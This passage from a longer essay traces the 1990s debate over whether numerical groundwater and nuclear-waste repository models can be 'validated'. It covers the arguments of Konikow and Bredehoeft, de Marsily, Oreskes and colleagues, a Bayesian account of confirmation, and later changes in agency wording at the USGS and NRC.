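Ghislain de Marsily and two other French hydrogeologists, Combes and Goblet, published a comment in the same journal later in 1992. They thought it excessive to give up on thorough testing because of Popper. They argued that a groundwater model rests on mass balance, a principle nobody seriously expects to see overturned, and on Darcy's law, an empirical observation. Darcy's law, they said, has been applied in a huge number of cases, and its few exceptions make little difference in most applications. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, revisits the exchange and quotes both sides.

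In their view, the uncertainty lies in the geometry of the aquifer and the values of the inputs, and validation exercises test these. They argued that modellers should use the model to predict data that were not used to calibrate it. A failed prediction would help refine the model, and a successful one would make its users more confident in it. They thought this added confidence was worth having even without certainty.

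They were surely right about mass balance and close to right about Darcy's law. But a model that satisfies both can still make a wrong forecast. The two models of the 10-kilometre aquifer both conserve mass and obey Darcy's law exactly, yet in one the water level falls twice as far as in the other.

Their second point, about unseen data, is stronger, though a lot depends on which data the modeller holds back. If a modeller calibrates the 10-kilometre aquifer on half of its wells and then predicts the other half, both models pass perfectly, which doesn't help to choose between them. If the modeller instead predicts the effect of a pumping test, at least one model will fail. In the Coachella Valley, the data from 1968–74 were new, but conditions had not changed much, because the big changes in recharge came a decade later.

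The hydrologist Vít Klemeš had already dealt with this in 1986, mainly for models of rivers. As Andréassian describes it, Klemeš proposed four tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, the modeller calibrates on one period and predicts another. In the second, they apply the calibrated model to a neighbouring river basin. In the third, the two periods must differ in climate, so that a model calibrated on wet years has to predict dry ones. In the fourth, both the basin and the climate change. Klemeš wanted to discourage exaggerated claims, but he later told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid the tests because they knew their models would fail.

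### Validation as a procedure

Chin-Fu Tsang argued that comparison with data is only part of validation. Tsang's 1991 article, "The Modeling Process and Model Validation", grew out of the 1989 paper and preceded Konikow and Bredehoeft's. Tsang divided modelling into six steps, from reviewing the data to applying the results, and wanted modellers to validate each one. This included justifying how they simplified the site as well as the match between the final curves.

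Tsang borrowed a list of eight methods from the literature on computer simulation. Only two compare results with part of a historical record or with new measurements. Others include asking specialists whether the model's structure is reasonable, asking them whether they can tell its output from real observations, and following one element through the calculation to check the logic.

Some steps, such as choosing the conceptual model, depend on the modellers' judgment. For these steps, Tsang recommended that two or more groups study the same site independently and then compare their work. Tsang thought this better than ordinary expert review, because reviewers rarely have time to go through the raw data and form their own view.

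Having two independent groups model the 10-kilometre aquifer is a good idea. One group might choose the lower recharge and the other the higher, and when they compared results they would find that the well measurements could not show which was right. A single group with a good fit might never notice this. But independent groups can make the same mistake, as they did about how the water spread at Las Cruces.

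Tsang also wrote that the general scientific community ultimately decides whether a model is valid. Konikow and Bredehoeft could accept most of the procedure and still object to this, because a forecast can be wrong even when the community agrees that the study was done properly.

In 1993, Charles McCombie and Ian McKinley of Nagra, the Swiss organisation responsible for radioactive waste, joined the debate in the journal *Ground Water*. They defended validation as the waste programmes understood it, which meant building enough confidence in a model for a particular use and did not require the model to be true. McCombie and other colleagues had written in 1990 that a model is robust if its errors either hardly affect the calculated performance of a repository or make it worse than the real performance.

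A regulator can use this approach by choosing the more pessimistic model for a given purpose. In the 10-kilometre aquifer, a town worried about its wells can plan on the first model, which predicts a larger fall in water level, while someone burying waste can plan on the second, which predicts faster flow. Neither model is cautious for both purposes, so the regulator has to fix the purpose before choosing. The approach also covers only errors that someone has thought of, since a regulator with only one model has no more pessimistic alternative to choose.

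### The authors' answers

In *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet* (1992), Bredehoeft and Konikow maintained that calling models valid misleads the public and makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". They agreed, though, that it was useful to go back to old predictions after some years and check how they had turned out.

In their editorial *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) developed the argument about how the public understands the word "validated". They shared Popper's view and thought that many scientists did too, but acknowledged that philosophers also held other views. Most of what they wrote did not depend on Popper. To the general public, they said, a validated model has an "aura of correctness" that many modellers would not claim for it. However many caveats modellers attach, people will still understand the word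 in its ordinary sense.

This is a claim about how people read, and a survey could test it. It is plausible enough, especially given the definitions that the agencies had published. It is also independent of the rest of the dispute in one respect, since the word could mislead even if de Marsily's tests worked perfectly.

Two decades later, *Ground Water* reprinted the editorial as one of the ideas that had influenced generations of hydrogeologists, along with Bredehoeft and Konikow (2012), *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial*. In between, Bredehoeft had turned to the conceptual model as the main source of trouble. According to Nordstrom (2012), *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, Bredehoeft argued in papers of 2003 and 2005 that modellers tend to treat their conceptual model as fixed, that more than one conceptual model will fit the same data, and that a good calibration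 does not ensure that the chosen one is correct. He added that running a model thousands of times with different inputs does not compensate for a wrong conceptual model. This matters for waste repositories, because assessors commonly use such runs to express their uncertainty.

### Which disagreements were about words

An agreed definition of "validation" would have settled some of the dispute. Andréassian complains that neither side gave a clear one in 1992, and that "correct", the word Konikow and Bredehoeft used in theirs, is as vague as "valid". Neither side thought that a test could prove a model true, and both thought that predictions were worth comparing with later measurements.

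Nordstrom, a USGS geochemist who sided with Konikow and Bredehoeft, discusses a 1971 study in which Langmuir used a geochemical model to show that shallow groundwater in a Pennsylvania limestone had dissolved as much calcite as it could hold. Some people would say this validated the model. Nordstrom agrees that the test was helpful and that the model worked well enough there, but asks why anyone needs to call this validation when the model may not work elsewhere. Nordstrom also asks whether "validation" is the right word if a model has to be validated again and again. De Marsily could have agreed with all of this except the objection to the word.

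Refsgaard and Knudsen proposed a compromise in 1996. They would call a model of a particular site validated if its accuracy stayed within acceptable limits during a period not used for calibration, but they held that a general modelling system could never be validated this way. Andréassian regards this as a synthesis of the two positions. It answers the complaint about guarantees, but someone still has to set the limits, and the word "validated" still gives outsiders the same impression as before.

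Other disagreements were about what models can do, and could not be settled by definitions. One was how much a successful test shows about a model. Jesús Carrera, a hydrogeologist who had helped to oversee INTRAVAL, and colleagues wrote in 1993 that an accurate description of the rock was "absurdly utopic", and that several models were usually about equally likely. They also noted that if the inputs are very uncertain, a prediction may miss the measurements by a wide margin even though the model represents the system well. Models are therefore harder to invalidate than Konikow and Bredehoeft's slogan suggests. Carrera's group proposed choosing among models by checking the pattern of their errors, asking whether the calibrated inputs were physically reasonable, and calculating statistical measures of fit. They hoped that treating models as simple theories would make the debate somewhat less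 dramatic.

The other substantive disagreement was about how far confidence from a test extends, and Andréassian's reassessment helps most here. Andréassian thinks validation is possible and necessary, but that people should judge a model's explanatory power separately from its predictive power. Explanatory power is whether the model includes the right processes, and predictive power is whether its numbers are accurate on data not used in calibration. The ecologist Hal Caswell had pointed out in 1976 that the same model could be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory.

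In the 1992 exchange, de Marsily's appeal to mass balance and Darcy's law concerned explanation, while the tests on unseen data concerned prediction. Konikow and Bredehoeft's cases were mostly models that had the right general physics and still failed to predict. Both sides can be right about groundwater supply, where a manager can correct the model as the wells respond. The regulator of a repository cannot make such corrections and has to rely much more on the explanation being right. Mass balance does not help much with that, because it holds in all the competing models. The regulator needs to know whether the shale leaks and where the brine comes from, and calibration had helped least with these questions.

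## 1994: the argument from logic that no model of an open system can be validated

Konikow and Bredehoeft had relied on Popper and on forecasts that went wrong. A critic could answer that philosophers disagree about Popper, and that better modellers might have made better forecasts. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that logic rules out verifying or validating any numerical model of a natural system, however good the data and the modeller. Their argument depended much less on Popper or on failed forecasts.

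Naomi Oreskes worked on earth science and its history, Kristin Shrader-Frechette was a philosopher, and Kenneth Belitz studied groundwater. They published their argument in *Science*, which has far more readers than the hydrology journals. Their examples came from hydrology and geochemistry, but they meant the argument to cover climate models and estimates of petroleum reserves too. They added in one sentence that it probably also applied to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

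Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz accepted that modellers have to test their models. In 1986 a US federal appeals court had found the government liable because it used a computer model to set emission limits for power plants without trying to find out how reliable the model was. Oreskes and her colleagues wanted to know what anyone may claim about a model once it has passed its tests.

They used "verify" to mean establishing that something is true. They thought "validate" had a weaker ordinary meaning, establishing that something is legitimate, as with a contract that nobody has nullified. In that sense they were willing to call a computer code valid if it was consistent and had no known flaws. They objected to the sense the agencies had adopted in the 1980s, in which a validated model "reflects the behavior of the real world". Their argument from logic therefore applies to validation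 as correct representation, but hardly to validation as sufficient accuracy for a stated use, which they disliked for other reasons.

### The argument in steps

The paper does not number its premises, but they can be set out like this:

1. To verify a model, or to validate it in the agencies' sense, is to demonstrate that it represents the real system truly.
2. Nobody can demonstrate that a proposition is true except in a closed system.
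3. A numerical model of a natural system is never closed.
4. More than one model can produce the same output, and errors within a model can cancel each other without anyone noticing.
5. If a model implies a certain result, and measurements show that result, it does not follow that the model is true.
6. So nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, either by reasoning or by comparing it with measurements.

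The three arguments, about closure (2 and 3), rival models (4) and matching predictions (5), are separate and have different weaknesses.

### Closed and open systems

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" illustrates closure with the example of someone who promises to stay home and work on a paper the next day if it rains. It rains, but a friend calls, finds the person out, and concludes that the statement was false. The friend later learns that the person left because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere, but it did not allow for every circumstance. The 1994 paper argues that only formal structures such as mathematical proofs are closed, because people fix the meaning of the symbols and nothing outside can interfere.

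This is not quite right as a statement of logic. If p entails q, and p is true, then q is true in any system, closed or open. Openness affects whether p entails q. The promise depended on an unspoken condition, "other things being equal", as the paper acknowledges in a note. Similarly, the equations for the ridge and the river entail a head of 5 metres for the recharge, transmissivity and boundaries that the modeller wrote down, and anyone can check this mathematically. But nobody can show that the modeller wrote down everything that affects the real water. The argument survives this correction, but it now rests mainly on the limits of what people know about the ground, and only a little on logic.

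The example also shows that a system's openness makes a model of it harder to refute, as well as impossible to prove. The paper puts less emphasis on the difficulty of refutation. In the example the prediction failed, but the friend was wrong to treat the failure as a refutation.

The paper uses "open" in several senses, some of which are more serious obstacles to validation than others. One is that some inputs are unknown. Hydrologists measure properties such as conductivity at a few points, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells, and the relation between the two scales is generally unknown. But an unknown input at least has a plausible range, so a modeller can run the model across that range and report how much the result changes.

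Other gaps come from averaging, which can matter for one question and not for another. Suppose a layer consists of flat beds, nine-tenths sand with a conductivity of 10 metres a day and one-tenth gravel with a conductivity of 100. A model that treats the layer as uniform, with the average conductivity of 19, will give exactly the right total flow along the beds. But if the porosity is the same throughout, water in the gravel moves about five times as fast as water in the model, so a contaminant would first reach a well in about a fifth of the forecast time.

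Processes that the model leaves out are harder to deal with. Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which molten rock cools, and Nordstrom recalls that his last estimate was about 20 million years. The accepted figure is 4.55 billion. Geologists who had estimated the age from the thickness of sediments were much closer, but people trusted Kelvin's figure more because it was quantitative. Varying Kelvin's inputs within reason would not have revealed the error, because it lay in his assumptions. In a chapter of Anderson and Bates's *Model Validation* (2001), Oreskes and Belitz asked the general question, "how does one quantify the error in a mistaken idea?"

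Finally, the system itself may change, as when a new town starts pumping. According to the 1994 paper, the geology was almost certain to change over the life of a repository, given enough time.

Because these gaps can be large or small, openness is a matter of degree. Oreskes accepts this in a later chapter, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. An open model is not necessarily a bad one, and the less people know about a system, the more open a model of it will be. Oreskes writes that poker, often given as an example of a closed system, is closed only if nobody cheats. The solar system is not strictly closed either, yet astronomers predict solar eclipses to the minute. Knowing that a system is open is therefore almost no help to a regulator deciding whether to rely on a forecast. The regulator needs to know what is missing from the model and how much it affects the answer.

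### Blaming the assumptions

The argument about rival models starts from the fact that a model alone rarely yields a testable prediction. A modeller has to add assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. For example, a geochemist calculating which minerals will dissolve in an aquifer commonly assumes that the water and rock are in chemical equilibrium, because data on reaction rates are missing. If the calculation disagrees with the water samples, the fault may lie in the model, the equilibrium assumption or the laboratory analysis.

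Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Oreskes gives a well-known case in the later chapter. If the Earth moves round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, the stars should appear to shift between winter and summer. Astronomers found no shift, and many rejected the theory. But the test relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that the stars were near enough for the shift to be visible, and that hypothesis was wrong.

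Nordstrom retells one of Duhem's own examples. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault and Fizeau found that it travels more slowly, and physicists concluded that the theory was wrong. Duhem pointed out that a different particle theory might still fit the result, and Einstein proposed one soon afterwards.

This part of the paper departs from a simple reading of Popper, in which scientists discard a model as soon as a prediction fails. Oreskes and colleagues cite the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Thomas Kuhn, who stressed that scientists routinely adjust their theories to fit awkward data. They said the acceptable amount of adjustment was still under debate. They also kept Popper's view that refutation is possible in principle and proof is not. These positions are somewhat hard to reconcile, because if a modeller can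 always blame an auxiliary hypothesis, a failed test shows only that something is wrong in the model or its auxiliary hypotheses. That is enough for a regulator, who relies on all of them together, but the modeller who has to make repairs needs to know which part failed.

A successful test leaves what the 1994 paper calls a worse dilemma, because nobody looks for the error. Two wrong assumptions may have offset each other, as when the low pumping estimate for the Blue River basin hid a fault in the model. Several models may also fit equally well, like the two versions of the 10-kilometre aquifer with identical water levels. The paper also points out that modellers often undermine their own tests. When they hold back half of the data for a later test, which some textbooks called verification, the comparison usually comes out badly and they adjust the inputs again, so the second half becomes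 part of the calibration.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued that science aims at theories that fit what people can observe, a property he called empirical adequacy, and that truth is out of reach. A calibrated model fits the observations, but only because someone keeps adjusting it. The 1994 paper therefore proposed saying that such a model has "forced empirical adequacy", and contrasted how that phrase sounds with how "verified" sounds.

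"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" goes too far in claiming that when two models fit equally well, the only grounds for choosing between them are such things as simplicity, elegance or political preference. That holds, at most, for the data already in hand. The paper's own example is the similar fossils in Africa and South America, which once fitted two theories, that the continents had drifted apart and that animals had crossed between them on land bridges. Geologists later chose between the theories using evidence from the sea floor that land bridges could not explain. Likewise, someone could measure the inflow to the lake to help choose between models of the 10-kilometre aquifer.

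In practice, choosing between rival models depends on whether anyone can collect the measurement that would separate them. For a town's water supply, a pumping test can often provide it. For a repository, it may be impossible to collect, because the decisive difference between two models may only appear after several thousand years.

### Affirming the consequent

The third argument again uses the promise to stay home and work on the paper if it rains. This time the friend finds the author at home, working on the paper, and concludes that it is raining. But the sun may be shining, and the author may have stayed in simply because the paper seemed important enough. Inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q" is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. A modeller makes the same mistake by reasoning that if the model were true, the wells would show certain levels, and since they do, the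 model is true.

Nordstrom lists three ways a match between a model's results and measurements can mislead. The modeller may have used the same measurements to set the inputs, which guarantees agreement. The measurements and the model may both be wrong. Or the model may give the right result for the wrong reasons. He also lists three ways a mismatch can mislead, including unreliable measurements and a calculation error in a model whose underlying concept is sound.

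The logic is sound, but it applies to every general claim in science. Darcy's law and the claim that aspirin relieves headaches both rest on predictions that matched observations. The 1994 paper accepts this and states that nobody can ever verify a scientific hypothesis. Philosophers had reached the same view decades earlier. In the 1920s the Vienna Circle tried to construct a science whose statements could be logically verified, but according to the paper the programme had collapsed by the 1950s. One of its sympathisers, A. J. Ayer, had already conceded that empirical statements can only be probable.

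If the argument applies equally to Darcy's law and to a model of Yucca Mountain, it cannot explain why people should trust one more than the other. The 1994 paper gives a partial answer: numerical models are very complex hypotheses, and the more complex a hypothesis is, the more obvious it becomes that nobody can verify it. A better answer is probably that a groundwater model has many inputs the modeller can adjust and has usually passed few tests it could have failed, whereas thousands of people have tested Darcy's law in conditions nobody chose to suit it. Those are differences in the evidence, though, and the fallacy is the same in both cases.

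The argument refutes only claims of certainty. An official who calls a model validated is wrong if this means that the model's truth has been demonstrated. The charge of affirming the consequent does not apply if the official means that the model has survived good tests and is likely to be accurate enough, because that is a claim about likelihood, not a deduction. De Marsily's group wrote in 1992 that they did not want certainty and would settle for engineering confidence. Oreskes and colleagues called this commendably honest, and said the public would react to it very differently from a claim that a model was verified.

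### How much a successful prediction is worth

After arguing that no model of an open system can be proved true, the 1994 paper turned to confirmation. According to the paper, each successful prediction supports a model without proving it, and the support grows with the number and variety of successes. The paper cited philosophers who express this support as a probability but did not include the calculation. The calculation is short, and it shows why some matches between prediction and observation support a model far more than others.

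Let M be the claim that a model has the main processes right, closely enough for the question being asked. M cannot be the claim that the model is true in every detail, because modellers leave things out deliberately. The probability of that claim is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Suppose that before a test someone gives M a probability P(M), and that the model's prediction then matches the measurements. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

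P(M | match) = P(match | M) P(M) / [P(match | M) P(M) + P(match | not M) P(not M)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(match | M) is the chance of a match if the model is right, and P(match | not M) is the chance of a match if some rival model is right instead.

If a model has a starting probability of 0.3 of being correct, and a correct model would match the observations with probability 0.9, which allows for measurement error, then the effect of a match depends on its rivals. If the rivals would have matched with probability 0.6, the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.39, only slightly higher than before. If the rivals would have matched with probability 0.05, it is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.89. The model did equally well in both cases, and the results differ only because the rivals were less likely to match in the second.

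| Chance that rival models would match | Probability of M after a match | Probability of M after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The top row is close to what happens in calibration. When every candidate has enough adjustable inputs to fit the data, a fit does not change the probability of M. The right-hand column shows that a miss lowers this probability only if the rivals were more likely to miss than M was. The drop is largest in the sharp test, where nearly all the rivals would have missed. The probability never falls to zero, because something other than the model may have caused the miss.

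Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they are independent. About seven matches of the 0.6 kind would then be as strong as one of the 0.05 kind. In practice, the tests are rarely independent. A rival that reproduces the water level in one well will probably reproduce it in the next well for the same reason, so the tenth well adds very little.

This supports Oreskes and colleagues in a dispute with Davis and colleagues at Sandia, who had argued that testing a model in conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes money and may lead to the rejection of adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues conceded that this may sometimes happen, but they thought that success in varied circumstances gives important support to the concept behind a model, and that failures show its limits. In terms of Bayes' rule, a test far from the expected conditions is worth paying for if models that agree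 under the expected conditions would disagree in the test. Modellers can find this out cheaply by running the rival models before drilling.

The 0.05 is the hardest number to defend. A modeller can estimate it from rival models somebody has built, but not from those nobody has thought of. For example, anyone who had assumed the Las Cruces models covered the full range of possibilities would have misjudged how far the water spread.

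A model that passes a test against past data can still give a wrong forecast. The 1994 paper noted that a small error in an input may not affect the fit to past data but may grow when someone extends the calculation. An error of one centimetre a year in the trend of a water level adds up to 10 centimetres over a decade of records, which is easy to miss, and to 10 metres over a thousand years. Conditions may also change. If a model has a 0.89 probability of being right after a good test, and there is an even chance that some outside change will upset the forecast, the chance that the model is right and nothing upsets the forecast is less than one half.

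### What the authors proposed instead

Oreskes and colleagues wanted scientists to describe laboratory tests, field tests and natural analogues as confirmation. "Validated" suggests that a model has passed or failed, whereas most models fit some of the data but not the rest. They also thought the word encouraged people to look for a positive result, and said they had never seen a paper in which researchers wrote that the data invalidated the model. One group had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations. The Department of Energy's assessment of Yucca Mountain had concluded that the site was "not disqualified", which in their view put the burden of proof on anyone who thought it unsafe.

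They recommended describing a model's performance in neutral terms, such as the accuracy of the fit, and grading it as excellent, good, fair or poor. They also preferred "bench-marking" to "verification" for comparing a code with an exact solution, partly because people use numerical codes where no exact solution exists. A grade leads people to ask what the standard is, and modellers can grade a model only relative to the data, other models of the same site, or their experience elsewhere.

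Words such as "good" and "excellent" are an improvement, but they share a problem the paper found in other people's definitions. Davis's group had asked only that a model be adequate for a given purpose, in this case compliance with federal regulations, and the paper objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Tsang had suggested relaxing a performance criterion if no model could meet it, and the paper asked who decides what is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as "good" too, and a resident of Nevada might be as reassured by "an excellent model" as by a validated one.

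Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz concluded that the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that they help people find things out. A model can strengthen a hypothesis that other evidence already supports, expose discrepancies in other models, or show which missing measurement would matter most. They cited the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had called models works of fiction. A model, like a novel, may ring true, but a reader may still ask how much of it comes from life. They added that a model can confirm its builders' biases, so models are most useful for challenging existing ideas.

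Much of this is good advice to a researcher, but a licensing board cannot postpone its decision until inquiry ends. The paper's most useful point for a board, made almost in passing, is that where public safety is at stake, the modeller must demonstrate how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence stops. Several defenders of validation would have described their own work in much the same way.

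### The letters in Science

In April 1994 *Science* printed letters about the paper from John Sterman of MIT, who studied the simulation of businesses and economies, and the ecologist Edward Rykiel. It also printed a reply by Oreskes, Belitz and Shrader-Frechette, *Response* (1994).

Sterman (2002) takes a position close to theirs in *All models are wrong*. He rejects validation in the sense of "establishing truthfulness" and cites the letter and the 1994 paper together as signs that people were coming to accept that all models are provisional. His emphasis is different, though. In his experience, models usually fail because the modellers drew the boundary too narrowly, hid their assumptions from the client or never asked whether the model suited its purpose, and rarely because they fit the historical data badly. He therefore wanted many kinds of test besides comparison with past data.

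Sterman's main example is DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links the world economy to the climate. Nordhaus had estimated from annual data that 64 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions stay in the atmosphere, and assumed that the rest leave almost at once. The model gradually removes the remaining carbon, with a time constant of 120 years, and none of the carbon ever returns. Real plants and oceans take up less as they fill, and they release some of what they have absorbed. The model therefore violates conservation of matter, and correcting this increases the warming it predicts from a given amount of emissions. Nordhaus's later model, RICE, conserves carbon, although Sterman still thought its treatment of carbon too optimistic.

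This example weakens the claim that only taste can decide between models that fit equally well. A critic could find the fault in DICE by tracking the carbon, without waiting for new temperature records. Such checks can rule out some models that fit past data well, but they cannot prove a model true.

According to Nordstrom, Rykiel defended the word "validation" in the letter, arguing that it means provisional acceptance and that modellers use it in a strictly technical sense. In *Testing ecological models* (1996), Rykiel repeated that such terms were technical, not philosophical, and held that a model's operation and data can be validated but its theory cannot. Excluding theory concedes a good deal to Oreskes and colleagues, who were mainly attacking the claim that a model represents the real processes correctly.

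Nordstrom answers by imagining two models for the same job, one "provisionally accepted" and the other "validated". He thinks most people would feel more comfortable with the second, even if the two phrases meant the same to the engineers. Calling the word technical does not help if agencies use it to explain to the public why a repository is safe. The objection is good when the audience is the public, but much weaker for an article in which ecologists define the term for other ecologists.

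Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, responded to the complaint that changing the vocabulary does not reduce uncertainty. Oreskes agreed, and said that this was the point, since "calling a model validated does not make it valid". Modellers would still need effective ways to judge their models, and language that conveyed those judgements to the people whose safety was at stake.

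### Forecasting particular events

In a later chapter, Oreskes turns from the word "validation" to the practice of forecasting, and looks at where scientists have predicted well. Weather forecasters are accurate a few days ahead. They work from enormous records, and the US National Weather Service issues about 10 million forecasts a year, so it learns of its mistakes quickly. Astronomers predict eclipses from a few quantities that hardly change. In both cases the events recur, and people have corrected the models many times after failures, which nobody has had the chance to do with a model of a repository.

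Oreskes argues that the more processes a model includes, the harder it becomes to tell whether a test of it means anything. She calls this the complexity paradox. She cites a 1973 analysis by O'Neill of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. As the number of variables rose, the bias from any one of them fell, but the total uncertainty grew because each variable added its own measurement error.

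She also describes a case in which the public took a forecast as fact. In 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the spring flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would reach 47.5 or 49 feet, depending on how much more rain and snow fell. Residents prepared for up to 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused between one and two billion dollars of damage, and the mayor said of the forecasters that "they blew it big". The Service had attached disclaimers, but local officials took the figures as limits. Nobody had called the model validated, so the case suggests that avoiding the word is not enough and that a forecast also needs a range that reflects its uncertainty.

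Oreskes wants scientists to offer "what if" scenarios instead of long-range predictions. With a scenario, the modeller doesn't have to guess how much farmers will pump, but the result still depends on how accurately the model simulates the effects of pumping. The Blue River model would have failed as a scenario too, because the correct pumping figures would have made its forecast worse.

Her claim that long-range forecasts are likely to be wrong is also too sweeping. In 2023 she, Geoffrey Supran and Stefan Rahmstorf published a study of the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003. Most of the projections proved accurate. They were for a single global average with one dominant influence, so they are more like the forecasts for the crater lake at Kīlauea than a forecast for 77 separate wells.

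Nordstrom's distinction between logical and chronological prediction helps to explain such results. A logical prediction, which he also calls phenomenological, states what follows from scientific principles under given conditions. For example, a small piece of sodium dropped into a beaker of water will react violently and catch fire. A chronological prediction states what will happen at a particular time. Nordstrom can confidently predict the sodium's reaction but not the date on which he will next do the experiment. The two kinds of prediction almost coincide for the planets, because their motions are regular and the laws are few. Geologists, by contrast, understand much about why Etna erupts but cannot say when it will erupt over the next thousand years.

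A groundwater model makes logical predictions that can be tested now, such as how far the water level will drop if a pump runs at a given rate, but a repository licence needs chronological predictions. A successful pumping test supports the model's account of the rock but provides no evidence about the climate or the wells people will drill in the year 5000. Nordstrom reports a common rule of thumb that a groundwater forecast deserves confidence only for about as long as the period covered by the data used in the history match, which for a repository would be a few decades.

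He concludes that there is nothing scientific about modelling a repository for 10,000 years, since nobody can test the result. This seems too strong, because length of time alone is not an obstacle. Physicists can predict with great confidence that about three-quarters of the plutonium-239 in a canister will remain after 10,000 years, although nobody has watched any for more than a century. Its decay hardly depends on anything around it. But how fast water might carry the plutonium away depends on fractures, rainfall and future drilling, all of which a modeller would have to forecast.

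## 1991 to today: how agencies changed the wording of their claims

Government agencies had to keep using models while hydrologists and philosophers argued about them. Some agencies kept the word "validation" but gave it a weaker meaning, some paired it with a softer phrase, and a few dropped the word. Several of these changes began before the papers of 1992 and 1994, so the dispute cannot have caused all of them.

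### Validation without a validated model

Davis and colleagues wrote a Sandia report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 1991, a year before Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper. They adopted the Commission's strict definition of validation but held that nobody could ever validate a repository model. To reconcile the two, they treated validation as a process of building confidence, which an applicant could continue without ever having a valid model.

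Davis and colleagues took the official definitions to require only assurance that a model was an adequate representation, although the Commission had written "correct". They defended this weaker standard by arguing that a scientist wants an explanation of everything observed, while a regulator needs a description good enough for one decision. A model that deliberately exaggerates how much waste escapes could satisfy a regulator even if it describes the rock badly.

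They admitted that the regulator would have to make a subjective decision about what was adequate. They suggested asking whether the tests were relevant to the model's use, how well the model did in them, how many tests were enough, and how well the model fitted what was known about the site, but they gave no numbers. The views were their own, and they warned that following their approach would not guarantee that the Commission accepted a model.

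### Ohio v. EPA

Agencies had a legal reason to keep validating models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used CRSTER, a computer code that calculates how a chimney's emissions spread, to limit the sulphur dioxide from two power plants, and the State of Ohio took the agency to court. In the 1986 ruling that Oreskes and her colleagues mentioned, the appeals court found that the EPA had acted arbitrarily. Davis and colleagues quote the judges' complaint that "no one has tested the model or cross-checked its predictions against reality" at the plants.

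The judges in that passage objected that nobody had compared the model with measurements taken downwind of the chimneys, which anyone with instruments could have done. They did not ask for proof. The ruling is therefore a good reason to test whatever can be tested at a repository site, such as how water moves through the rock near a tunnel. It is much less useful for a release thousands of years from now, which no instrument can check. The ruling may also help explain why agencies were reluctant to give up the word "validation", since opponents could quote an agency in court if it said its models could not be validated.

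### The Geological Survey drops the word

The U.S. Geological Survey went furthest in changing its wording. In a memorandum dated 5 February 1993, the acting chief of its Office of Ground Water sent staff a copy of Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper and asked all users of groundwater models to read it carefully. The acting chief also told them to use the paper's terms, such as "history matching" and "model testing", when they reported results.

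The USGS said that choosing one term over another would not change how much confidence a particular use of a model deserved, but might help convey that confidence to readers and remind modellers of it. This seems right, since a model of the Coachella Valley that fits the old water levels and fails under heavy recharge is equally unreliable whichever term is used. The memorandum required no new tests, so on its own it could only make the reports more candid.

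The Survey was also in an easier position than the waste agencies. It publishes studies, and somebody else usually decides what to do about them, so it had little need for a word meaning that a model has passed.

### The regulators' white paper

Staff of the US and Swedish nuclear regulators presented a joint approach to model validation at a conference in Paris in 1994. Their paper, *Model validation from a regulatory perspective*, said that full scientific validation of repository models "may be impossible". Their longer 1999 white paper, NUREG-1636, called it a practical impossibility.

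The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's white paper still had "validation" in its title, but the staff explained in a footnote that they used "validation", "confidence" and "confidence building" interchangeably. They also thought "prediction" was perhaps the wrong word for calculations about a repository, and preferred "estimate". They wrote that the best anyone could expect was an estimate of performance under stipulated future conditions.

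Their working standard had two parts. A model needed an adequate scientific basis, which ruled out conjecture, and it had to be sufficiently accurate for its intended use. They thought that no standard answer existed to the question of how much validation is enough, because it depended on how far the safety argument relied on the model. They proposed a strategy of six steps:

1. Plan how to show that the repository meets the safety limits, and state which barriers and models the plan relies on.
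2. Decide how much confidence each of those models needs.
3. Find out how much support each model already has from theory and earlier tests.
4. Compare the support with the need.
5. If the support falls short, decide whether to change the plan so that it relies less on that model.
6. Otherwise gather more evidence, from theory, laboratory and field tests or natural analogues, and compare again.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the limit on the dose to a person living near the site is 15 millirem a year, and that the canisters and the rock both hold back the waste. With both barriers in the calculation, the dose is 0.1 millirem. If the applicant assumes that the rock does nothing, and that whatever leaves a canister reaches people at once, the dose is 6, still under the limit. If the applicant gives no credit to the canisters, the dose is 40, well over it. The case for safety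 therefore depends on the model of how canisters corrode, and the model of the rock needs little support. If chemists come to doubt the corrosion model, the applicant can either pay for more corrosion experiments or rely more on the rock, but relying on the rock would require much stronger evidence for the rock model.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and here it does not depend on the rock model being right, because the relevant calculation leaves out the rock. The strategy is weaker where an applicant uses the models to rank their own importance. A rock model that omits a fast path to the wells could make the canisters look unimportant, so the corrosion model would get less scrutiny than it should.

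The staff saw a related difficulty with cautious assumptions. People can usually judge only qualitatively how cautious a model is, because a repository's actual performance may never be known. An assumption that is cautious in one model may also stop being cautious when modellers link that model to another.

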